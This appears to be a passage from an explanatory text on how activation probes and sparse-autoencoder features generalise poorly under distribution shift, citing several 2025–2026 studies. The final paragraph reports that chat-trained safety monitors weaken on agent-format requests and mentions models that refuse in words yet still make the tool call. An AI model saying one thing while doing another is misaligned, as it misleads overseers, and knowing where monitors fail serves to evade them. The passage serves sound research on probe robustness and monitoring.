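Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 datasets and tested them under covariate shift on eight, for example by translating the prompts into another language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. They compared ordinary probes with probes built on features from sparse autoencoders, the kind of network that found drains in chest X-rays. On average, the sparse autoencoder probes transferred worse than the ordinary ones, although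 the researchers had hoped that such recognisable features would transfer better.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but when the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, about 29% of its original advantage over guessing. They also tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to the French phrase.

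Shortcuts were not the main cause of the drop in AUC. Removing features that seemed irrelevant to the task raised the AUC under shift by 0.02 on one task and 0.05 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. The "living room" feature was relevant, but only in English. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" can therefore make a probe seem more general than it is.

Retraining a probe on a new kind of task can often restore its accuracy. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes became much less accurate on new kinds of task, especially those with long answers, but new probes trained on those tasks could still do well. The activations still contained information about correctness, but in a different form. This is concept shift for the probe, so the developer needs labelled examples from the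 new task.

Probes vary in how well they work on text unlike their training data. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance on new collections of text, apparently because they had learned to recognise languages and topics. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes performed poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations, which are both common in agent work. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes a more robust probe, which detects when a model mixes up facts in its prompt. Without retraining, it still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models tested when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting material. However, they changed only one of these at a time, while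 a move from chat to tool use changes several things at once.

*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) tested whether a pattern in the activations that separated safe from unsafe requests in chat also worked on requests in an agent's format, with a role description and a list of tools. The pattern separated these requests less well, and the models also behaved less safely. A monitor trained only on chat could therefore become less reliable in the same setting where the model needs more supervision. Before relying on such a monitor, a developer should test it on labelled examples of tool use, including cases where the model refused in words but made the tool call anyway.
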